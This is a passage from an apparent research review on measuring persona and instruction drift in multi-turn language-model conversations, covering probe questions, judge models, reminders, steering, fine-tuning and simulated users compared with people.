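The evaluator can score the model's ordinary replies or pause the conversation to ask a *probe question*, a fixed question meant to reveal whether the condition still holds. Because the question is the same each time, differences between early and late answers can't come from changes in what the user asked.

A probe can also disturb the conversation it is supposed to measure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in an early study of drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe and generated a new reply. The probe and its answer were never added to the conversation. To test the instruction "Always reply in French", for example, they asked what a tourist does in London and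 ran a language detector on the answer. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instructions as the rounds went on.

Probes are harder to score when the answer has no fixed form. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They converted each answer to a vector and defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one. This measure can rise even when the client keeps the same persona. For example, a client who has just discussed his debts for ten messages will probably mention them when asked about his worries.

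Probes and ordinary replies can also give opposite results. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three judge models completed the observer's version based on the conversation so far. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

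| Persona | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Model's own answers | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| High | Judges' ratings | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | Model's own answers | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Moderate | Judges' ratings | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| None | Model's own answers | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| None | Judges' ratings | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The models described themselves as consistently at the end of the conversation as at the start, but their dialogue showed fewer symptoms. This is probably because a questionnaire about symptoms, unlike a question about the afternoon's meetings, directs the model back to the persona description still in its prompt.

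The questionnaire was also a weak test of the moderate persona. Models with no persona scored 14.9, only 1.9 points lower than models playing that character, whereas the judges' ratings separated the two groups by 11.8 points. A steady score on a probe is therefore good evidence of a lasting condition only if models without the condition score differently.

In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the gap between the high-symptom characters and the models with no persona shrank by about a quarter, from 16.1 points at turn 6 to 12.2 at turn 18. Turn number explained only 1.3% of the variance in the judges' ratings, partly because the personas differed so much from one another and two of the four groups hardly changed.

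Drift may not explain all of that loss. The topic may have moved away from situations where symptoms would show, and judges may rate a long transcript differently from a short one. Agreement between the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The researchers found excellent agreement between the judges and five psychologists, but they tested this on 20 single narratives, not on long conversations.

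An agent can also seem normal in conversation but fail a probe. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The software sent the persona prompt only at the start of a session, so on later turns the model received the conversation but not the instruction to be Paul. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions run this way showed at least one sign of failure, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the persona prompt on every turn.

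In another test, the user's message didn't address Paul by name. None of the ten agents treated Paul as someone else, so a person reading those replies would have found nothing wrong. But when the user asked directly who was speaking, all ten identified themselves as Claude. This question tests only which identity the model claims, and the model might still have kept Paul's tone or humour.

Ordinary replies should be the main measure for most conditions, because they are what users read. Probes help diagnose why replies drift. If the replies have drifted but the model still describes the persona correctly when probed, the instruction is still reaching the model but not shaping its replies. If the probe fails too, the software may no longer be sending the instruction, which is worth checking.

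### Drift and justified change

A model can stay consistent with its earlier replies without following its assigned condition. For example, a simulated student who abandons the assigned learning style in the first reply and never returns to it is still consistent from one reply to the next. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of consistency in models playing students, patients and chat partners. One measure was the share of lines consistent with the persona description, and another checked each line for contradictions with any earlier line. When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, played a student, it scored 0.93 for consistency with its earlier lines but only 0.51 for consistency with the description.

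Scoring against the original description has the opposite weakness, because it can treat every change as a fault. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single turn. That is clearly drift, but a patient who never improved, whatever the therapist did, would also be unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes in tone or outlook.

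To separate the two, the evaluator should write down in advance which traits may change, what would justify a change and how long it should last. A gruff innkeeper might soften towards a traveller who finds his lost dog, but not towards every guest who says good evening. The judge needs to see the earlier conversation as well as the reply, and should decide both whether the trait has changed and whether anything in the conversation justifies the change.

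Paired conversations give a stronger test. Suppose 100 conversations with the nonchalant assistant are calm until the tenth message, when the user reports chest pains in half of them and a burnt dinner in the other half. If the assistant turns serious in 46 of the 50 medical conversations and 5 of the 50 dinner conversations, it is mostly responding to the emergency. If it also turns serious in 30 of the dinner conversations, it would probably have done so in many of the medical ones without an emergency. The conversations should continue after the emergency is over, because a justified change becomes drift if the assistant is still serious when the user is choosing a film.

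Debates are a harder case, because a debater may change position after a good argument. In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model filled in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions whether they were supporting or opposing the proposal, and some GPT models assigned to oppose it became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Movement towards the middle from both sides looks more like a general tendency towards neutrality than persuasion by the better argument, although both sides may have argued well. If the condition is "argue against this proposal", the movement counts as drift whatever caused it.

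### Length, topic and partner

A fall in adherence between early and late replies doesn't show that length caused it, because users often talk about different things later on. These invented scores for nonchalance show how large the error can be:

| | Early replies | Late replies |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Emotional questions | 3.4 | 3.2 |

If users begin with practical questions and end with emotional ones, the score falls from 4.4 to 3.2. Only 0.2 of that 1.2-point drop comes from length. If users instead calm down and turn to practical matters, the score rises from 3.4 to 4.2, and the persona seems to grow stronger. To fill in all four cells, the evaluator has to present the same topics in different orders.

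Much of the early evidence also didn't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the partner had its own instruction, such as to be joyful, and the tested chatbot gradually adopted it. The researchers also tried a partner without an instruction and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't explain the drift, but that partner was still a language model that reacted to every reply.

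In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues removed the user's reactions to the model by preparing every user message in advance. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The model's own replies stayed in the history, as in a replay test. Each model went through every set of messages twice, in different orders, which keeps the effect of one awkward question from being mistaken for an effect of dialogue length.

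In their answers to the test questions placed after these dialogues, the models moved back towards their behaviour without a persona, and their replies within the dialogues followed a similar pattern. Judges' scores for the character's knowledge, style and consistency all fell, more so in conversations made up of ordinary requests than in interviews about the character. Replies with a persona also became harder to tell apart from replies without one. The researchers found 41% fewer groups of words that distinguished the two after the full dialogues than with no history.

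The difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared histories with the same number of tokens. No dialogue came close to filling a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so truncation doesn't explain why the models lost the persona. However, the interview questions also referred to the persona, for example by asking about the vampire's childhood, while requests such as one for a shortbread recipe did not. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of these references.

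Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones tested. The full dialogues were longer than 99.99% of conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so the results at shorter lengths matter more for most products. Because the user never reacted, the experiment can't show what happens when a person enjoys a persona, such as a vampire, and plays along.

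Topic had a large effect in a study of the default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no other role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, then found the direction from the average role to the default assistant. A reply's position along this direction indicates how close the model is to its default persona, so no judge has to read the reply.

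The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

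The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore depended more on what the user had just said than on the position of the previous reply. Lu and colleagues point out that the user's message depends on the earlier conversation, so the history could still have an indirect effect.

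These results matter for testing a persona because the unconditioned baseline can also change during a conversation. For one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, "nonchalant" was among the five traits least like the default assistant. If an emotional conversation changes the baseline's usual manner, a comparison with its first reply will mismeasure the persona's effect. The evaluator should instead compare the persona and the baseline at the same turn and on the same topic.

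Measuring a partner's effect on a model requires a comparison in which only the partner changes. Ko and Geiping had each model debate a different model and also a copy of itself, with the same topic, length and roles, and compared its last replies. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. Across 17 pairs, the two models ended up 23.6% closer together on average, but results ranged from 68.0% closer to 1.3% further apart. The models also moved a long way in other directions, so they weren't simply averaging their styles.

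Luo and Laban found that how recognisable a persona was across conversations depended on the conversation partner. They used a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when conversations with the same persona form a tight group, well apart from the others. With GPT-4o-mini playing the client, the score was 0.60 when another copy of that model responded and 0.10 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. In a separate experiment, drift decreased when they labelled each earlier message from the client's point of view, as its own or its partner's. An evaluator comparing partners should therefore keep the format of the history the same.

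Averaging across models can also hide the ones that keep their personas. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the judges' ratings of the high-symptom character fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the moderate character, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings rose by 0.3 points while GPT 5.1's fell by 4.7. A steady score is not good evidence of persistence if it had little room to fall, as with the low-symptom character, whose ratings began at 0.1 out of 36. Similarly, a model that rarely uses exclamation marks would appear to keep following an instruction not to use them.

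### Reminders, training and steering

A system prompt normally remains at the start of everything the model reads, so an instruction stated once is usually still there at reply 20. Li and colleagues found that the share of LLaMA2-7B's attention that went to the prompt dropped with each new round but stayed roughly level within a reply. Attention means the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The drop coincided with drift, but the researchers present it only as a possible cause.

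*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating the instruction reduces drift, using 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who described the school day to a friend. After every four messages, judges rated only those four on a scale from 0 to 54.

In four of the five interventions, the model was either told to remember its persona (a reminder) or given the whole persona description again (reinjection). This happened either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved from its first value by more than a set amount. In the fifth, another model compared recent ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about particular behaviours.

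| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

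All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Intervening only when drift was detected had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of interventions. Models given general reminders or the whole persona usually drifted often enough to trigger four or five interventions, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could first have an effect. Without any intervention, the score fell 20 points in total, roughly 8 of them by the second rating. The early fall may partly reflect a student describing the most eventful parts of the day first.

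The 87% result needs further caution because the specific instructions came from the same judges' ratings, on the same 18 symptoms, that measured success. A model told to show more of the symptoms the judges had not detected should score better on that scale, even if the character as a whole is no more convincing. An evaluator could check this with a different measure, such as asking people to identify the persona from a late reply. This version also gave its specific instructions in response to detected drift, with no comparison that gave them on a fixed schedule.

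The effect of a prompt faded quickly. In the groups on a fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points on average in intervals without a prompt and changed by less than 1 point in intervals with one. Each prompt was visible to the model for only one reply, and each rating covered two replies, so the design mainly shows that the model responds to a prompt it has just read. To find out whether the effect lasts, the evaluator should leave several replies after the prompt and score each one separately.

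Repeating the persona more often can work very well. In Fraile Navarro's reconstruction, sending the persona on every turn prevented all the measured failures, and restoring it after it had gone missing brought Paul back in all ten sessions tested. The persona could also last for a while without its prompt. After a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else on the next turn. After a single automated status check, all ten agents showed some failure. These results come from one model and mostly concern its identity, but they show that a suitable conversation can help maintain a persona.

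Training can make a condition last longer, and sometimes strengthens it. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for lines consistent with the persona description. Its consistency score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in mental-health conversations and 20.6% in lessons, and stayed high as conversations lengthened to 60 turns. The reward and the score were the same measure, so people's judgments are stronger evidence. These also favoured the trained model, but covered only ten dialogues.

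*Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic deliberation, measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker of each turn. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by 0.128 on average for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. After fine-tuning, the speakers often became easier to recognise as the simulation went on. The paper suggests that this happened because the growing conversation came to resemble the format of the training data. Fine-tuning reduced the change in accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, which could fairly easily happen by chance, so the improvement in late turns is more interesting than the smaller average change.

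A model can also return to its trained persona after an ordinary reply. Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first reply in a conversation, then asked a trained model to "Tell me more". Models trained only to imitate a teacher's answers went back to sounding like the ordinary assistant more often than models also trained on their own reflections and conversations. With the full training, a classifier recognised the persona with an F1 score of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. This is good evidence that a model can recover its persona after one ordinary reply, but not that it can maintain the persona over 20 turns.

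Steering acts on every token, so its strength doesn't depend on how far back the instruction is. Lu and colleagues used a conditional form called activation capping, which moved a model's position along the assistant direction back to a threshold whenever it fell below it. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for dangerous personas, without reducing performance on four general benchmarks. Most of this evidence comes from single replies, with a few longer case studies. Capping also keeps the model close to its default assistant behavior, so it could weaken a nonchalant persona. To maintain that persona, a developer would have to find and test a direction for nonchalance instead.

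Comparisons between methods often leave out the question of persistence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for example, compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours by adherence, coherence and relevance, none of which shows how long a behaviour lasts. Li and colleagues did compare three ways of strengthening a prompt by turn, using LLaMA2-chat-70B:

| Method | How it works | Result by turn |
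|---|---|---|
| Prompt repetition | Repeats the instruction before user messages | Strongest in later turns |
| Classifier-free guidance | Runs the model with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference at each token | Very strong in the first round, but much less effective later |
| Split-softmax | Increases attention to the instruction at each token | Stronger than repetition early on, weaker later |

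A test of only the first reply would have favoured classifier-free guidance, which did poorly in longer conversations. Applying the guidance at every token was evidently not enough to make its effect last.

The researchers made the comparison fairer by adjusting each method until it caused about the same loss on a general knowledge test. Otherwise, the most forceful setting could have won simply because it was allowed to do more damage to the model's other abilities. The comparison covered only five instructions and one old model, so its ranking may not hold for current models. An evaluator choosing between a reminder and steering for the nonchalant assistant could follow the same procedure by setting both to the same loss of general ability, running both on the same openings, and comparing the scores at replies 1, 10 and 20.

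## Live tests with a simulated user

Only live tests include the user's reactions, and simulated users make these tests cheap. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, while one with a paid participant cost $5.33. But the result depends on how the simulated user behaves, so the evaluator needs some evidence that people would behave similarly.

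### Setting up the test

The evaluator fixes the scenarios and opening messages before seeing any results, and uses the same ones with and without the condition. A scenario gives the simulated user a situation, a goal and some facts. For example, the rent is three days late, the user wants to know about eviction, and they haven't read the lease.

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied human-like behaviour in chatbots. They wrote 120 short questions and had a language model adapt each one to eight scenarios. A question about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity became part of a message about burnout in one version and about planning a trip in another. The researchers intended these openings to elicit the behaviours they were counting. A test of nonchalance also needs openings that don't invite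 it, because otherwise it will only measure how relaxed the assistant can be when encouraged.

The simulated user should be a different model from the one under test, because two copies of a model tend to settle into a shared style, as Ko and Geiping found in their debates. Ibrahim and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the user and also tested it as a chatbot, so in a quarter of their dialogues both speakers were the same model.

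The simulated user's instructions should leave out the condition and be identical in both runs. A simulated tenant who knows that the assistant is supposed to be relaxed may praise its tone or play along. The tenant can still notice the tone from the replies, as a person would. If the evaluator needs to adjust the instructions, it's safest to use baseline conversations, because otherwise it's easy to keep adjusting until the persona does well.

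The simulated user and the model both vary from run to run, so the evaluator needs to repeat at least some scenarios to find out how much the results vary by chance. Suppose the effect of the nonchalance instruction varies between scenarios with a variance of 0.3, and between runs of the same scenario with a variance of 0.6. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is √(0.3/S + 0.6/(SR)). Running 50 scenarios once gives a standard error of 0.134, and running each of them twice reduces it to 0.110. Running 100 scenarios once takes the same number of conversations as running 50 twice but reduces it to 0.095, so new scenarios add more precision than repeats.

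Stopping rules differ across studies. Ibrahim and colleagues ended every dialogue after five exchanges. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ended a dialogue when the simulated user reported twice in a row that it had reached its goal, or after ten exchanges. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated learners and ended a session when the learner had mastered the topic or had been stuck or overloaded for some time, or after 15 exchanges.

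A rule based on the user's progress can end conditioned and baseline conversations at different points, which makes their late replies hard to compare. With a fixed length, the two sides may just exchange thanks once the tenant has an answer, and those replies are an easy test of nonchalance. One solution is to give the user further problems to raise, such as a broken boiler and a noisy neighbour, and to record separately when the user would have left.

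Finally, a judge scores each reply for adherence and, in a separate pass, the whole conversation. The judge should be a different model from the simulated user. Gong and colleagues made this a rule of their benchmark, but in their main run they used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both roles. They repeated some of the judging with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the tested models, which had to guess the simulated user's emotions, and the simulated user itself supplied the correct labels. On one set of personas, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 42% of the labels, compared with 18% to 23% for two Claude models and a smaller Gemini. It may be better at recognising emotions, or it may simply label them as another copy of itself does, and changing the judge can't show which.

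### A prompted general model

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose model instructed to play a person. Ibrahim and colleagues gave theirs the scenario, its own first message and a page of rules. It had to keep messages brief, mix questions with statements, and avoid slang and excessive politeness. It also had to avoid being too agreeable, with a rule not to "overly affirm or agree with or flatter" the chatbot. Excessive flattery and agreement was one of the main problems the researchers had to correct as they tried several versions of the prompt.

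The live test ran 960 five-turn dialogues between a simulated user and each of four models, which gave 4,800 replies per model. Three judge models checked each reply for 13 behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. Each judge checked for each behaviour three times, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it in most of their checks. A word count measured a fourteenth behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns.

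All four models had similar profiles, with a lot of empathy and validation and few claims to have a body. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. A test of isolated questions would have missed those appearances, although a behaviour also has more chances to appear in five replies than in one.

A reply was also more likely to show one of these behaviours when it followed another that did, especially for the rarer kinds. The condition appears to reinforce itself, but some of this pattern would occur anyway because the behaviours were more common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The simulated user may also have contributed by repeatedly asking about the chatbot's childhood.

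The researchers checked their simulator in two ways. Crowd workers read 290 of the dialogues and rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. Then 1,101 people each talked to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. They rated the version with many behaviours 4.00 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot, but it doesn't show that people would draw out the behaviours as often as the simulated user did, because the researchers used prompts to set how often the behaviours appeared.

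### A rule-governed user

A prompted model is free to wander away from its scenario. BRIDGE, the simulated user that Chen and colleagues built for *TurnFlow*, limits that freedom by dividing each user turn into three steps:

1. **Perceive.** A language model reads the assistant's latest reply and records what it did, what it asked, and whether it met the user's current aim.
2. **Decide.** Fixed rules turn that record into an action, such as correcting the assistant, supplying a missing fact, pointing out a contradiction or moving on.
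3. **Generate.** A language model writes the action as a message in the user's voice.

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant to read the lease. The first step records that the assistant gave advice but didn't say whether eviction was likely. The rules select "press for an answer", and the last step produces "I've read it. Can they throw me out or not?" If two assistants both fail to answer, the user should respond with the same action even when their wording differs, which makes their conversations easier to compare.

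Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler simulated users on 40 scenarios. A conversation passed if the user revealed all the important facts, presented the final challenge correctly, and neither solved the problem nor contradicted itself. BRIDGE passed in 35 scenarios. A user with a preset action for each turn passed in 14, and a prompt-only user, which had the whole scenario and chose what to reveal, passed in 3. In one scenario, the prompt-only user had to choose a children's camp that fit a budget and a swimming lesson. It raised the budget and moved the lesson, which removed the conflict the assistant was meant to notice.

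These figures measure how faithfully the simulated user followed the scenario, not how closely it behaved like a person. Three annotators rated 40 of BRIDGE's conversations 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a small audit can't cover the noisy, emotional or inconsistent behaviour of real users.

They also replaced the language model inside BRIDGE with two others and reran 100 scenarios. The success rates of the four tested models changed by at most 4 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of language model inside BRIDGE had little effect. The rules and scenarios stayed the same, so the reruns don't show whether a simulated user with different rules would have given the same results.

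For a persona test, the rules are both the attraction and the weakness of this design. They should depend on what a reply does for the user, not on whether it fits the persona, because otherwise the simulated user would be aware of the condition. But someone still has to write a rule for how a worried tenant reacts to a breezy answer, and a live test is partly supposed to find out how people react to such answers.

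### A user trained on one person's chats

Zhu and colleagues, who also ran the history-rewriting experiment, trained simulated users on real conversations instead of writing such rules. Five volunteers chatted with a role-playing model and rated its replies, each contributing about 1,000 messages. For each volunteer, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, to write that person's next message from the conversation so far. The training data also marked where conversations had ended naturally, so the simulated users could learn when to end a conversation.

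To test the simulated user, the researchers had it write a message at each point where the person had written one in conversations kept out of the training data. A judge model then had to pick the human's message from each pair, and it would be wrong half the time if it couldn't tell them apart.

| Simulated user | How often the judge picked the wrong message |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-35B | 0.2% |
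| Prompted DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.0% |
| The same, with a profile of the person | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B trained on the person's chats | 56.1% |

Training clearly made single messages much more convincing. The error rate varied between volunteers, and for one it was 68%, which means the judge often found the simulated messages more human than the real ones. More importantly, this test also uses fixed contexts, so a good score doesn't show that the simulated user still resembles the person after ten of its own messages. The volunteers had also all talked to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and may react differently to another.

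In the main experiment, the five simulated users talked with 16 models playing ten characters. Each combination was run twice, for a total of 1,600 conversations. GPT-5.5 judged a sample of replies on general role-playing quality and every whole conversation on criteria such as character stability, pacing and memory.

GPT-5.4 scored highest on single replies, with 4.73 out of 5 against 4.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on whole conversations, 4.32 to 4.18. On a third score, based on what each volunteer had liked in the past, four different models came first across the five simulated users. Qwen3-Max came first for one of them and thirteenth for another.

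The model with the highest overall score isn't necessarily the one that stays in character best, so an evaluator of personas should look beyond the overall scores. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for character stability but came second overall. Grok 4.3 scored 4.38 for stability, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, but only 2.67 for the whole conversation, with very low marks for plot progress and variety.

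The conversation scores also depended more on the judge. Zhu and colleagues had two other models rejudge a sample and compared their rankings of the 16 models with GPT-5.5's:

| Second judge | Rank correlation, single replies | Rank correlation, whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.84 | 0.53 |

With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the conversation rankings from the first and second runs correlated at 0.97. More conversations would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement, which is about how to judge them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead of 0.14 points should be treated with caution for the same reason.

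Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their scores match people's preferences. When the volunteers had rated two replies in a conversation differently, scores based on the general criteria put the replies in the same order only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Scores based on criteria drawn from the volunteer's own past ratings did so 61% of the time if the judge also saw the person's next message. Zhu and colleagues didn't have people rank all 16 models, so the experiment can't show whether the volunteers would have preferred the same models as their simulated counterparts did.

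### Simulated users compared with people

*SimulatorArena* gives the more favourable evidence. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help with maths problems or writing from one of nine models, then rated it. GPT-4o simulated the same users in conversations with the same models and rated the results.

With basic instructions, the simulated users were wordy and polite. Their tutoring messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each person's habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback. The average fell to 24 words, and the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. When GPT-4o rated the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83, a little higher than the 0.77 for simulated conversations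 with profiles.

There are two reasons to think these correlations overstate how good the simulator is. First, they are computed across 27 groups, one for each combination of a model with a difficulty level or document type, so having more trouble with hard problems is enough to raise a simulator's correlation somewhat. Second, the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was trying to reproduce. Someone who became curt because the tutor was unhelpful would be profiled as curt, which gives the simulator some information about the tutor.

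Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They had 451 people act as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated users in place of the people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

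The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, while GPT-4o, simulating a customer, did so in 1%. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. People also complained more directly when something went wrong, while the simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else.

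Neither special training nor better instructions solved the problem. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to simulate users or write like people than it did with human users, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, this brought its politeness closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did, and its overall score on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

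The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users ranked models correctly. Zhou and colleagues used a single agent for the human comparison and tested whether its success rate with simulated users matched its success rate with people. Suppose three assistants succeed with 60%, 50% and 40% of people but with 75%, 68% and 61% of simulated users. The rank correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would overstate every success rate by at least 15 points.

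Dou and colleagues described a particular person's habits to their simulator, while Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini general advice on being more human. Both found that an ordinary prompted model is too wordy and polite.

The study by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing a condition. Some participants talked to one model under three different instructions: adapt to the user's knowledge, explain everything, or teach by asking questions. Others compared three models. KnowSim, the study's simulated learner, keeps a record of the concepts it has understood, updated after each reply. Where people showed a clear difference between two instructions, KnowSim's measures differed in the same direction in 29 of 37 comparisons (78%). For clear differences between models, they did so in 24 of 35 (69%).

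On interaction quality, the only measure all the simulators shared, agreement with people ranged from 64% for a prompted model to 77% for KnowSim. KnowSim agreed with people on only one more of the 22 comparisons than the best prompted model did. Agreement also varied with the kind of user. In maths, KnowSim matched all 13 differences found among novices but only half of those among people with intermediate knowledge, so a simulator that works for one group may do no better than chance for another.

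### What an agreeable partner does to a persona

An overly cooperative simulated user, such as a customer who agrees too readily, makes a task easier to complete. When the model being tested is conditioned, such a user, for example a tenant, can also help produce the behaviour that the evaluator is measuring.

A simulated user can echo the tone the assistant was instructed to use. For example, the assistant says the late rent is no big deal, and the simulated tenant answers, "Ha, fair enough, I'll stop worrying." The assistant's next reply now follows two relaxed messages, so it is easier to keep relaxed. The baseline doesn't benefit from this echo, so the instruction looks more effective than it would be with people who stay worried. None of the studies above measured this directly, but Ko and Geiping's debates showed that language models copy their partners' style, so a simulated user,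 which is also a language model, may do the same.

A cooperative simulated user may also never provoke the assistant into dropping its persona. Suppose 30% of real tenants tell the assistant to take them seriously, and it drops the persona in half of those conversations, so it fails with 15% of tenants. If only 5% of simulated tenants say this, the test will find failures in 2.5% of conversations, one-sixth of the real rate.

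An agreeable simulated user can also end a lapse too soon. A simulated tenant who ignores an alarming remark and asks a calm question makes it easy for the model to recover, while real people who keep returning to the remark may make recovery much harder. As in the two-state example, how easily the model recovers can matter more over a long conversation than how often it lapses.

The bias can also go the other way, because a simulated user that writes long, courteous paragraphs may lead a terse persona to write the same way. The effect could be large for models as easily influenced as GPT-4.1 nano was in the debates. Adding more simulated users won't reveal the problem if they all write like this.

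To look for echoing, the evaluator can have the judge score the user's messages for nonchalance as well as the assistant's. Invented averages for the last five turns might look like this:

| | Assistant | User |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, without the instruction | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Simulated user, with the instruction | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| People, without the instruction | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| People, with the instruction | 3.3 | 2.6 |

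The instruction raises the simulated user's nonchalance by 1.6 points but people's by only 0.3. This suggests that the simulated user's style may be reinforcing the assistant's, but doesn't prove it. To test this, the evaluator can rewrite the simulated user's messages in plain language without changing their content, keep the assistant's earlier replies, and regenerate the final reply. If the new reply scores well below one regenerated with the original messages, the user's wording was raising the score.

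Provocation is easier to control. The evaluator can have some simulated users object at a set point, for instance by saying "You're not taking this seriously" in their sixth message, and do the same in the baseline. This tests how the assistant responds to an objection, but measuring how often people object requires real conversations.

### Checking the simulator

An evaluator should repeat at least part of the test with another simulated user. Ibrahim and colleagues retested two of their chatbots with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the user. They also tried one user who wanted emotional support and another who was sceptical. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but relationship-building remained the most common category each time.

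The replacement simulated user should run on a different model and also behave differently. Two models prompted with the same instructions may both be too agreeable, in which case matching results would be misleading. Comparing a prompted user with one trained on real chats is more informative.

The evaluator also needs to compare the simulated conversations with human ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks covering every domain. The evaluator can then check whether the main conclusion holds for human users, and whether simulated and human users differ in message length, objections and when they leave. If the evaluator uses human conversations to improve the simulator, they should keep a separate set for this check.

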